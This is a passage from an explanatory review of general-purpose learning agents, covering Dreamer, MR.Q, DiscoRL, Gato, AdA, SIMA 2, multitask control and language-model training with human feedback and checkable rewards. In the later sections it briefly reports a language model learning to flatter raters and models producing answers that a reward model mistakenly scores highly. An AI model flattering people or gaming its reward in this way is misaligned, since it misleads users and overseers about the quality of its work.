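| Robot control from images | The same 20 tasks | 1 million steps | Beat the previous best |
| BSuite | 23 small environments that test specific skills, such as memory | Set by the benchmark | Beat the previous best |

Dreamer also beat PPO on every benchmark. These results are much broader evidence for one learning rule than DQN's 49 games, because the tasks differ in their inputs, their actions and how often they give rewards. But a few things changed between benchmarks. Image tasks used a different type of encoder from tasks with sensor readings. Hafner and colleagues also adjusted the replay ratio, which sets how much Dreamer trains on stored experience for each new step, to suit how much experience each benchmark allowed. They found that a higher replay ratio predictably improves performance.

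Dreamer's developers removed its techniques one at a time on 14 varied tasks to find out which ones mattered. Every technique helped on average. The treatment of the world model's codes mattered most, followed by the scaling of returns and then the probability method for rewards and values. But each technique was critical for only some of the tasks and made little difference to others. Dreamer therefore works across many kinds of task partly because it combines techniques that each address a difficulty found in some environments. People still had to find these techniques, but they could build them in once instead of adjusting the algorithm for every task.

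In another test, the researchers stopped parts of the training from shaping the world model's codes. Dreamer relied mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs and much less on predicting rewards and values. DQN and MuZero learn mainly from rewards and values, which provide little information when rewards are rare. Images provide plenty to learn from at every step, even before the agent scores.

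### Diamonds in Minecraft

The video game Minecraft was the cleanest test of the fixed settings, because training took too long for extensive tuning and Hafner and colleagues used the defaults. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world and lasts up to 30 minutes. To get a diamond, the player must obtain a series of 12 items, such as an iron pickaxe, many of which depend on earlier ones. Previous programs had needed recordings of human play or a specially designed sequence of lessons to do this.

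Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer ten times, and in every run it found diamonds within 100 million steps. PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA never found any, although some of them got as far as the iron pickaxe. Each Dreamer run took nine days on one graphics processor, whereas VPT, an earlier system that learned from human recordings, had used 720 for nine days.

The paper equates 100 million steps with about 100 days of play, but at its stated rate of 36,000 steps per half hour, they would take about 58 days. The 20 minutes or so that an experienced player needs to get a diamond covers one successful attempt and excludes the time spent learning the game. Finding a diamond at some point in weeks of play is much easier than finding one in a typical episode.

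Dreamer also played an easier version of the game, in which it could craft an item with a single action instead of arranging materials on a screen as human players do. Hafner and colleagues made blocks break faster, because an agent whose choices are partly random would almost never hold down a button for hundreds of steps in a row. The result shows that the learning rule can discover a long chain of useful steps without a demonstration, though people had adapted the game to suit it.

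A successor, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds by practising inside a world model trained on recordings of human play, without playing the real game during training. This is a different achievement, because the recordings show what successful play looks like.

### MR.Q: learning to predict without planning

Dreamer's imagined practice takes a lot of computation. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that world models help mainly because learning one makes the network represent situations in a useful way, whether or not the agent then uses the model to practise or plan. Their algorithm, MR.Q, learns to make predictions as a world model does, but otherwise works much like DQN.

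MR.Q first converts the situation and a possible action into a list of numbers, which we can call a description. It trains the description to predict the immediate reward, the description of the next situation, and whether the episode will end. Leaving out the last of these, the loss is roughly

(predicted reward − reward)² + λ × (predicted next description − next description)²

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. Separate networks then use the descriptions to estimate values and choose actions. They never see the original image or sensor readings, so only the encoder has to change with the type of input.

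Fujimoto and colleagues support this design with a proof for a simplified case in which values are weighted sums of the numbers in the description. They show that ordinary temporal-difference learning and calculation from a learned model then arrive at the same values. The error in those values has an upper limit that depends on how well the description predicts rewards and next situations. This limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, so small prediction errors can still add up to large errors in the values. The full algorithm uses more flexible networks, so the proof motivates the design but does not guarantee that it will work.

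MR.Q used one set of hyperparameters across 118 environments from four benchmarks, covering Atari games and simulated robots. It was competitive with both specialised and general methods, and it trained and ran much faster than the general methods that use world models. However, TD7, a specialised method for continuous control, did slightly better on one of the robot benchmarks, and Dreamer did better on Atari with a much larger network.

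MR.Q's results make it less likely that a broad learning rule needs imagined practice. Both algorithms learn to predict the results of their actions, which fits the theorem that general agents must contain a world model in some form, but MR.Q does not use its predictions for imagined practice.

### DiscoRL: a learning rule that a computer discovered

People designed all these learning rules. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used meta-learning, which here means learning the rule itself from the experience of many agents. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already done this on a smaller scale with simple tasks.

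If a learning rule had one adjustable number, such as the learning rate, we could tune it by trial. We would train many agents, calculate whether a slightly higher rate would have earned them more reward, adjust the rate, and repeat. DeepMind's method, DiscoRL, adjusts all the weights of a neural network called the meta-network in the same way.

1. Each agent plays its own game. It produces a policy and estimates of value, as well as extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
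2. The meta-network takes in a short stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards, and calculates targets for the policy and the extra predictions.
3. The agent's weights change to bring its outputs closer to those targets. DQN also learns from targets, but it calculates them with a fixed formula.
4. The system estimates how a small change to each weight in the meta-network would affect the reward the agents earn after learning. It adjusts the meta-network accordingly.

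The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. After discovery, the researchers freeze it and use it to train new agents from scratch. Although this single trained network is involved in every task, it fits the one-learning-rule reading because it does not play any game itself and each agent it trains learns only one.

Oh and colleagues discovered two learning rules, Disco57 from the 57 Atari games and Disco103 from those games plus ProcGen and DMLab. The numbers below come from a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

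| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used for discovery | 128 | 206 |
| Computing | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86, better than earlier published rules | Similar |
| ProcGen | Better than published methods | Better still, but used for discovery |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | Better still |
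| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Lower than Disco103 | Close to MuZero |

The Atari score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. On the human-normalised scale, 13.86 is 1,386%. But the rule was discovered using the same games, so the score is weak evidence of generality. The results on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are stronger evidence because those games were not used to discover either rule.

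Disco103's improvement suggests that more varied experience leads to a more general rule. However, discovering Disco103 also took nearly twice as much computation, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from variety.

Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be, although nobody had programmed the system to predict either.

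### How far does Disco103 stretch?

Two smaller studies in 2026 tested Disco103 outside DeepMind. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN on six tasks, using small networks that received lists of numbers instead of images. For the Atari games, the input was the console's 128 bytes of memory. Gaspard trained five agents per method on each task for 4 million steps. Higher scores are better.

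| Task | DQN | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −82 | −97 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 |

DQN was ahead on four of the six. It was behind on Seaquest, but the gap there is small compared with the differences between agents. DeepMind developed Disco103 with much larger networks that learned from images for far longer, so Gaspard's test does not contradict the rule's published scores. The test suggests that the rule's advantage depends on the kind of agent it trains and how much experience that agent gets.

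Gaspard also meta-learned a new rule from 16 randomly generated environments. It beat an untrained rule on all 26 games tested, but it was worse than DQN on all six tasks in the table. The generated games lasted only 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, but in Acrobot an agent has to build up momentum before it gets any benefit. The new rule's agents had almost never succeeded at Acrobot after 500,000 steps, although four out of five learned to do so by the end. One possible reason for the slow start is that the rule was trained on too few problems with delayed benefits.

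Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103 on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, with the rewards multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Disco103 worked well across the whole range. It keeps a running internal memory of an agent's training, and when Luo repeatedly reset that memory, the rule no longer worked well with rewards multiplied by less than 1. Disco103 had thus developed its own way of handling different reward sizes, a problem that Dreamer's designers solved with formulas.

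Other results were less favourable. In DeepSea, where an agent finds the reward only after a long series of correct moves, Disco103 could not reliably solve deeper problems than DQN could. When Luo reversed the effect of the actions in Catch, Disco103 at first seemed to adapt better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared when both methods could store the same amount of past experience. DQN had been learning from a larger store of old examples, most of which were wrong after the change. A comparison of two learning rules can therefore depend on a setting outside both rules, such as how much past experience each method stores.

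In DiscoRL, people also still choose the agents' networks, the form of the updates, the method for improving the meta-network and the games it learns from. In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) pointed out that people also define the set of possible rules that the system searches, and would have to expand it to include a truly different idea of reinforcement learning. He also doubted that a series of small improvements could lead to unlimited innovation, and suggested that language models that write code might explore more freely. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) takes up this approach, but still keeps the agent's network, the optimiser and the training loop fixed.

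### What 160,000 training runs show about settings

Dreamer and MR.Q show that one set of hyperparameters can work on many tasks, but not how close it comes to the best settings for each. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for other algorithms in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They used nearly a million GPU hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, from tasks including simulated robots and Atari games. All the algorithms learned offline, from fixed recordings, so they could not try an action and see the result. The findings therefore do not apply directly to Dreamer, MR.Q or DiscoRL.

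They compared three ways of choosing hyperparameters for six of the algorithms: using the defaults in a popular software library, using the median of each setting across the best 10% of training runs in other environments, and tuning each algorithm separately for each dataset. The interquartile means below are on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the policy that produced the recordings scores 1.

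| Choice of settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 |
| Middle values from other environments | 0.70 |
| Tuned for each dataset | 0.93 |

Better defaults provided half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task, which is encouraging for using one configuration across tasks. Good settings for different tasks often lie in overlapping ranges, so a value near the middle is usually reasonable. The other half is harder to get because the best values and the most important settings both change from task to task. In Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. In the robot tasks, the most important setting for an algorithm called ACT was usually the learning rate, but in some environments it was the number of actions ACT plans at once.

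The gap may be smaller for Dreamer, because its normalisation is meant to make the same settings suit more tasks and because it can collect new experience to correct its mistakes. But Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer's fixed settings with other algorithms, not with a version of Dreamer tuned for each task. Dreamer can beat a tuned specialist and still perform well below what it could achieve with tuning. Sensitivity to settings also occurs outside offline learning. Omi and colleagues cite an earlier study of tens of thousands of agents that learned by trial and error, in which details such as the initial weights could matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

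The choice of tasks can also change which method wins. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 robot datasets, between a fifth and a quarter of the sets had a different winner from the full collection of 57. A comparison on six tasks, such as Gaspard's, could easily give a different result on another six. Dreamer's results are less vulnerable to the choice of tasks because they cover more than 150, provided that those tasks represent the ones people care about.

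### Who sets the reward and the task boundaries?

The benchmarks differ from one another much more than Atari, chess and Go do, but they all run in simulators, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. People have also defined success as a number, and most tasks have a clear beginning and end.

A signal that a round has ended can strongly affect how well a rule learns. Luo trained A2C, an older learning rule, on Catch with and without this signal, though the rounds ended in both cases. A2C scored 0.996 with the signal and 0.0007 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect play. An artificial signal at regular intervals restored the score to 0.992. Removing the signal harmed Disco103 much less in a small version of Breakout, so rules differ in how much they depend on it. Disco103 beat DQN on one of two tasks that never ended and lost to it on the other.

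A more general problem, Lehman notes, is that designing a reliable reward for a complicated real-world task remains unsolved. Current meta-learning cannot solve this because it takes the reward as given. He gives the example of a language model that learns to flatter people because flattery earns good ratings. A better learning rule might only make the model flatter them more effectively. In Minecraft, too, people chose the diamond as the goal and decided which items would earn rewards along the way.

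The evidence therefore supports the view that one learning rule can work across a wide range of simulated control tasks, as long as people specify the task and the agent can practise extensively. It does not show that an agent left in an unfamiliar setting could work out what is worth doing.

Like DQN, Dreamer starts each new task from random weights. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model for many domains as a direction for future work.

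## One trained network across many tasks

An agent that starts each task from random weights has no earlier skills to lose. When many tasks share one set of weights, a change that improves performance on one task can worsen it on another, which researchers call interference. Training one network for many tasks is therefore a harder test than using one learning rule to train a separate network for each task.

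A toy case with two games shows how interference arises. Suppose the same screen appears in both games, and the network's output for it is a single weight, w. The right output is 1 (move up) in game A and −1 (move down) in game B, so the squared errors are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The gradient is the slope of the error, and training moves the weight in the opposite direction. At w = 0, the gradient is −2 for game A and +2 for game B. These cancel, so w stays at 0 and both errors stay at 1, although two separate networks could each reach an error of 0.

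Training on the games one after the other is no better. If the network learns game A first, w reaches 1. If it then trains only on game B, w moves to −1 and the error on game A rises from 0 to 4. This loss of earlier learning during new training is called catastrophic forgetting.

Differences in the size of rewards cause a third problem. If rewards in game B are ten times as large, its squared errors count a hundred times as much. Joint training then settles at w ≈ −0.98, where the error on game A is about 3.9, higher than before training.

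The conflict disappears if the network's input identifies the game. Suppose the network also receives a label, +1 for game A and −1 for game B, and multiplies it by a second weight, u. Its output is then w + u in game A and w − u in game B. With both weights at 0, the gradients are as follows.

| Weight | Gradient from game A | Gradient from game B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| u | −2 | −2 | −4 |

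The same value of u works for both games, and both errors are zero when w = 0 and u = 1. Joint training therefore needs something that identifies the task and enough weights to treat tasks differently. In the extreme, though, the label could select a separate set of weights for each game, which would be the trivial case of several networks stored in one file.

### Gato: images, words and actions in one sequence

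DeepMind's Gato was an early attempt to handle very different tasks with one set of weights. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 1.2 billion weights. A transformer takes in a sequence of small units called tokens and predicts what comes next, so the team had to turn everything Gato would see or do into tokens.

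- Text becomes pieces of words, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a series of squares of 16 by 16 pixels, read row by row.
- A button press becomes a whole number below 1,024.
- A continuous quantity, such as the force on a robot's joint, goes onto a scale from −1 to 1. The scale has 1,024 equal steps, numbered from 32,000, so a force of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.

To play a game, Gato receives the tokens for the current screen, predicts the tokens for an action, carries out the action and receives the next screen. It usually also receives the start of a successful demonstration, which identifies the task, as the label does in the toy case.

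Gato learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Separate specialist agents first learned the simulated tasks from reward. The team recorded their play and kept the episodes that scored at least 80% of what the specialist could achieve. Gato then trained to predict the specialists' actions, along with text and image captions. This avoided the problem of reward scales, since Gato never had to predict a reward. But because Gato relied on trained specialists, its results show that one network can store many skills without showing that it could have discovered them by trial and error.

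Gato is a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots, stacking blocks with a real robot arm, captioning images and chatting. It scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and an agent specialized for the task scores 100%. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, but the specialized agents that supplied its Atari training data played better. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

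### The Adaptive Agent: learning a new task with fixed weights

Gato's memory was too short to hold a useful demonstration of an unfamiliar task, so its developers had to change its weights to teach it one. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) learns new tasks without any change to its weights, an ability researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA's training in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10^40 possible tasks.

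An XLand task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might become a purple cube when they touch. Some of the rules may be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. If AdA tries one pair of objects in the first trial and finds that it can't then reach the goal, it can try a different pair in the second.

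Reinforcement learning adjusted AdA's weights to increase the reward it earned over a series of one to six trials, so the most useful skill to learn was using early trials to do better in later ones. This is meta-learning, as in DiscoRL, except that AdA stores what it learns about a new task in its memory rather than in new weights. An automatic curriculum chose tasks from a pool of 25 billion, picking those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time.

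AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks generated in the same way as its training tasks. It kept improving up to 13 trials, which was more trials than it had ever had in training.

People and AdA also attempted 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved from trial to trial, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human median. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than the scores themselves. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

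The failure with the tool suggests that AdA's learning ability depends on what its training tasks required. All the test tasks also took place in XLand, with the same controls and kinds of rules as the training tasks. AdA is good evidence that one network can learn quickly within a large family of tasks, but it was not tested outside that family.

### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in late 2025, plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) further trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model, first on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. In the ten environments used for training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced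 human players.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, neither of which it had trained on. It beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 managed only two types of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. Each task had 15 different starting set-ups, so the 26 categories do not amount to a 52% success rate. People who knew other video games but had never played these two succeeded on their first attempt at about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks.

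These results are better evidence of transfer than AdA's, because the games' graphics, menus and rules did not appear in the action training. They contrast with the failures of DQN's successors on slightly altered Atari games. However, the web has a lot of material about Minecraft, so Gemini's pretraining already covered the game extensively. ASKA only came out in 2024, so it is the better test.

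SIMA 2 had to combine Gemini's general knowledge with what it learned from play. Without the action training, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%.

The action training also caused some forgetting. To limit this, the team mixed the game recordings with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on. The table shows how SIMA 2's scores differ from those of the Gemini model without action training.

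| Test | After imitating people | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Training on mixed data reduced interference but did not remove it. The agent lost a fifth of its science score when it learned to play games, which is a considerable loss. The SIMA Team calls the losses minor, which is fair compared with agents that can no longer hold a conversation after training only on actions.

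SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new game. In one experiment, it practised a fixed set of ASKA tasks while Gemini graded each attempt from 0 to 100, using the grades as the reward instead of a hand-written one. Over several rounds of training, its scores rose above 50, the threshold for success, across the whole set. Unlike AdA's adaptation, this learning changed the network's weights.

### One agent for 200 control tasks

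Gato and SIMA 2 relied heavily on recorded examples. Reinforcement learning on many tasks at once is harder, because the data the agent learns from changes as its behaviour changes. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduces a benchmark for studying this, with 200 tasks and a written instruction for each. Its agent, Newt, first learns from demonstrations and then practises all the tasks together, with a single world model.

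*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Newt with MR.Q, which learns to predict the results of its actions but does not plan with those predictions. One MR.Q network trained on all 200 tasks, which included walking, handling objects, navigation and arcade games. It learned faster than Newt at first, but the two finished with similar scores.

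The team also kept 28 tasks out of training. The scores below are averages on a normalised scale.

| Further practice on each new task | Newt | MR.Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Training on 200 tasks therefore gave neither agent much immediate skill at a new one. Both improved quickly with practice, but practice on each new task produced a separate, modified copy of the network. Because both agents were pretrained, comparing them also cannot show how much pretraining sped up their learning.

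Obando-Ceron and colleagues looked for signs of interference inside the network. They compared MR.Q with a version that had no prediction training and received the sensor readings and instruction directly. On two groups of tasks, it took 89 and 66 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in MR.Q's internal representations, but only 21 and 15 for the simpler version's. The simpler version also had many more inactive units. Learning to predict seems to help the network keep different situations apart, as the label did in the toy case. But the simpler version matched or beat Newt on all four groups of tasks in that comparison, so prediction training is not essential for learning many tasks together.

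### How researchers measure transfer

The difficulty of a test on new material depends on what is new. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains one policy on 100 games and tests it on the same games with new random seeds, which change details such as the layout of a level. A good score rules out memorising particular levels, but the test doesn't measure performance on games the policy has never played. AdA was tested on new goals and rules in a familiar world, and SIMA 2 was tested in new worlds. Results also depend on whether the weights stay frozen, since a network that needs 200,000 steps of practice has learned part of the skill during the test.

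Most tests only count an agent's successes, but Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) propose a way to find the step at which it goes wrong in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. They use families of tasks that change in a regular way. For example, the agent might drive a car around an obstacle to a goal, starting one unit further left in each task. They train a separate network, called a certificate, on demonstrations of the first few tasks. The certificate assigns a number to every situation. This number should be zero or more wherever the car is safe, fall with every step towards the goal, and be negative at the obstacle. It should also fall from one task to the next.

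Suppose the four situations on an agent's path through a new task get the values 5, 4, 4.5 and 3. The rise from 4 to 4.5 breaks the rule, so one of the four situations, or 25%, is a violation. The researchers found that agents with fewer violations solved more unseen tasks. When there are obstacles, part of this link follows from how violations are counted, because every step after a collision counts as one. The certificate is also a trained network, and it needs good demonstrations.

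The agents trained on 4 or 5 tasks and were then tested on 6 or 15 new ones from the same family. With obstacles, most of the algorithms performed poorly, including some designed to generalise, and in some runs more than 90% of the situations were violations. Without obstacles, two of the specially designed methods did consistently well. Moving the start or the goal is a much smaller change than switching to another video game, so transfer can fail even between very similar tasks.

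He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, give a mathematical account of when one set of weights can work across different kinds of task. They studied a narrower job than playing, which is to estimate the future reward that a given policy will earn. They set the weights of a transformer by hand so that each of its layers carries out one round of temporal-difference learning on the experience in its input. When a reward turns out higher or lower than expected in situation x, the network also corrects its estimate for situation y, in proportion to

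κ(x, y) = exp(x·y/δ)

where x·y is a measure of how similar the situations are and δ is a fixed setting. Suppose x·y is 1 for two similar situations and 0 for two unrelated ones. If δ is 1, a surprise affects the similar situation about 2.7 times as much as the unrelated one. If δ is 0.2, it affects the similar situation about 148 times as much. A large δ suits tasks in which values change gradually from one situation to the next, and a small δ suits tasks in which they change abruptly.

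The team proved that the same weights can serve all tasks whose values fit one choice of δ. They then trained only the size of each layer's corrections on one type of simulated robot-arm task and tested the network on other types. It transferred well among four types, such as placing an object on a shelf and sliding a plate, but failed on pressing a button, which needs a very different δ. This clearly explains one way transfer fails. It does not show that a fixed network can control all the tasks it can evaluate, because the network never had to choose an action in the experiment.

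### When joint training helps and when it hurts

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's size on Atari alone. It beat the average human on 44 games, compared with Gato's 23, so adding hundreds of other tasks seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. One possible reason is interference between tasks, and another is that Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data. The team expected a larger network to do better, but kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

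*Mixture-of-World Models* reports a much smaller loss. Its single agent scored 110.4% of the human level on average across 26 Atari games, compared with 114.2% for a set of 26 separate networks. The single agent had half as many weights in total. It combines shared layers with "experts", parts of the network that specialise in particular tasks, so it avoids some interference by sharing less. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of sharing alone.

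Results in robotics are similar. In *RoboCat* (2023), a single agent handled 141 task variations with several kinds of robot arm, both simulated and real. On a standard block-stacking test, it did about as well on average as earlier networks trained only for stacking. It did well on the harder simulated tasks only when its network was large enough.

Joint training helps more clearly when the agent has to learn a new task. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training, then taught them to a smaller version of Gato from a limited number of demonstrations, varying what the network had learned beforehand.

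| New task | All kinds of data | Only tasks of the same kind | Only images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best, by a small margin | Second best | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than the same kind | Close to the maximum | Helped |
| Atari boxing | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

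Training on images and text helped with the apple task, perhaps because its 3D world looks fairly natural. Reed and colleagues suspect that training on the other data did not help with boxing because the game's screen looks so unlike that data. In another test, the full Gato's robot stacking data showed only a red block being placed on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time on a real robot, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

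The variety of earlier tasks matters, and so does their similarity to the new one. The Adaptive Agents Team trained networks of two sizes on pools of 200 million and 25 billion XLand tasks. The larger pool led to better scores on new tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger network. This comparison isolates the effect of variety better than Gato's does, because all the tasks came from the same generator.

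Gato, MR.Q and SIMA 2 are strong evidence that one network can hold hundreds of skills, though individual skills sometimes suffer. The evidence for transfer to new tasks is more mixed. It is strongest when the new task shares its appearance, controls or goals with earlier ones, and even then the network usually learns the task faster rather than being able to do it immediately. SIMA 2 is the main exception, since it could do some tasks in a new game straight away, but it had the benefit of a model trained on far more than games.

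## General-purpose language models in use

DeepMind built SIMA 2 on Gemini, a general-purpose language model. By late 2026, the strongest models of this kind, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, write software, prove theorems, translate and operate computers. They are the broadest evidence for the one-trained-network reading. But companies sell them with tools and other software, so it takes some work to determine how much of their competence comes from the network.

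### Predicting the next token

Language models are first pretrained on vast amounts of text. The network, usually a transformer like Gato, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is −ln(p), the same measure used to score Centaur's predictions, where p is the probability assigned to the token that actually follows. For example, training makes "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is".

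This loss does not refer to any particular task, but text contains examples of many tasks. Predicting the next word of an English-French phrasebook takes some knowledge of French, and predicting the next line of a chess record takes some knowledge of chess, but nobody has to write a reward for either. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights, could pick up tasks such as translation and simple arithmetic from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

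A network trained only in this way continues text, whether or not the continuation is helpful. It may follow a question with five more, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

### Rewards from people and from checkable answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that turned GPT-3 into an assistant.

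1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the network learns to imitate them.
2. The network produces several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%.
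4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version it started with.

People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This method works for requests that have no single right answer. However, the reward model only imitates human judgement, and a language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

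Mathematics and programming allow a more reliable reward, since a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1*, by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), gives one of the fullest public accounts of this kind of training. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and training scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

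DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to recheck earlier steps.

If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. DQN had the same trouble with Montezuma's Revenge. A network with random weights would never write a correct proof by accident, so this kind of reinforcement learning depends on pretraining to make success possible.

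### What people add to the algorithm

Every stage of training adjusts the same set of weights in small steps, using backpropagation to compute the direction of each step. This part of training is a single algorithm, but its objective changes from stage to stage, and a finished product includes much more than this algorithm.

| Part | What it contributes | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Network and weight updates | Storage of everything learned in training | The same procedure in every domain |
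| Training data | The range of subjects and skills | Developers, who collect, filter and mix it |
| Graders | The definition of success | Human raters, reward models, software tests and proof checkers |
| Tools | Web search, calculation, running code | Mostly ordinary programs |
| External memory | Notes and facts that last between sessions | Files and databases |
| Teams of agents | Division of a large job into parts | Several runs of one or more networks |

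People still have to prepare data and graders separately for each domain. DQN's developers could use the score from the Atari console, but somebody has to build a grader for legal research and collect suitable problems. A language model's learning rule can therefore be the same for law and algebra while the preparation differs a great deal. If a single algorithm should spare people from redoing their work for every task, training with graders is weaker evidence for one than pretraining, which uses the same loss for every domain.

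A customer who uses a single language model product may receive answers from several networks. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, many questions about biology and cybersecurity go automatically to less capable models as a safety measure.

### Breadth in late 2026

The same page compares the model with its predecessor and with GPT-6 Astra on a wide range of work. The scores are percentages.

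| Benchmark | Kind of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9 | 41.3 | 20.8 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 56.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| AutomationBench | Business processes | 31.4 | 51.4 | 41.4 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 83.5 | 89.3 | 79.5 |
| RoboDojo Sim | Controlling simulated robots | 27.6 | 64.9 | 29.8 |
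| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 65.6 | 74.2 | 57.2 |

The Remote Labor Index is the most informative of these about breadth. To create it, Mazeika and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% a year later, which is a large improvement, but it still falls short of the professional on most projects.

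Another way to measure progress is by the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls its measure a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

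Time horizons are easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's time horizons also come from software tasks, so a long one mainly shows strong ability in one field.

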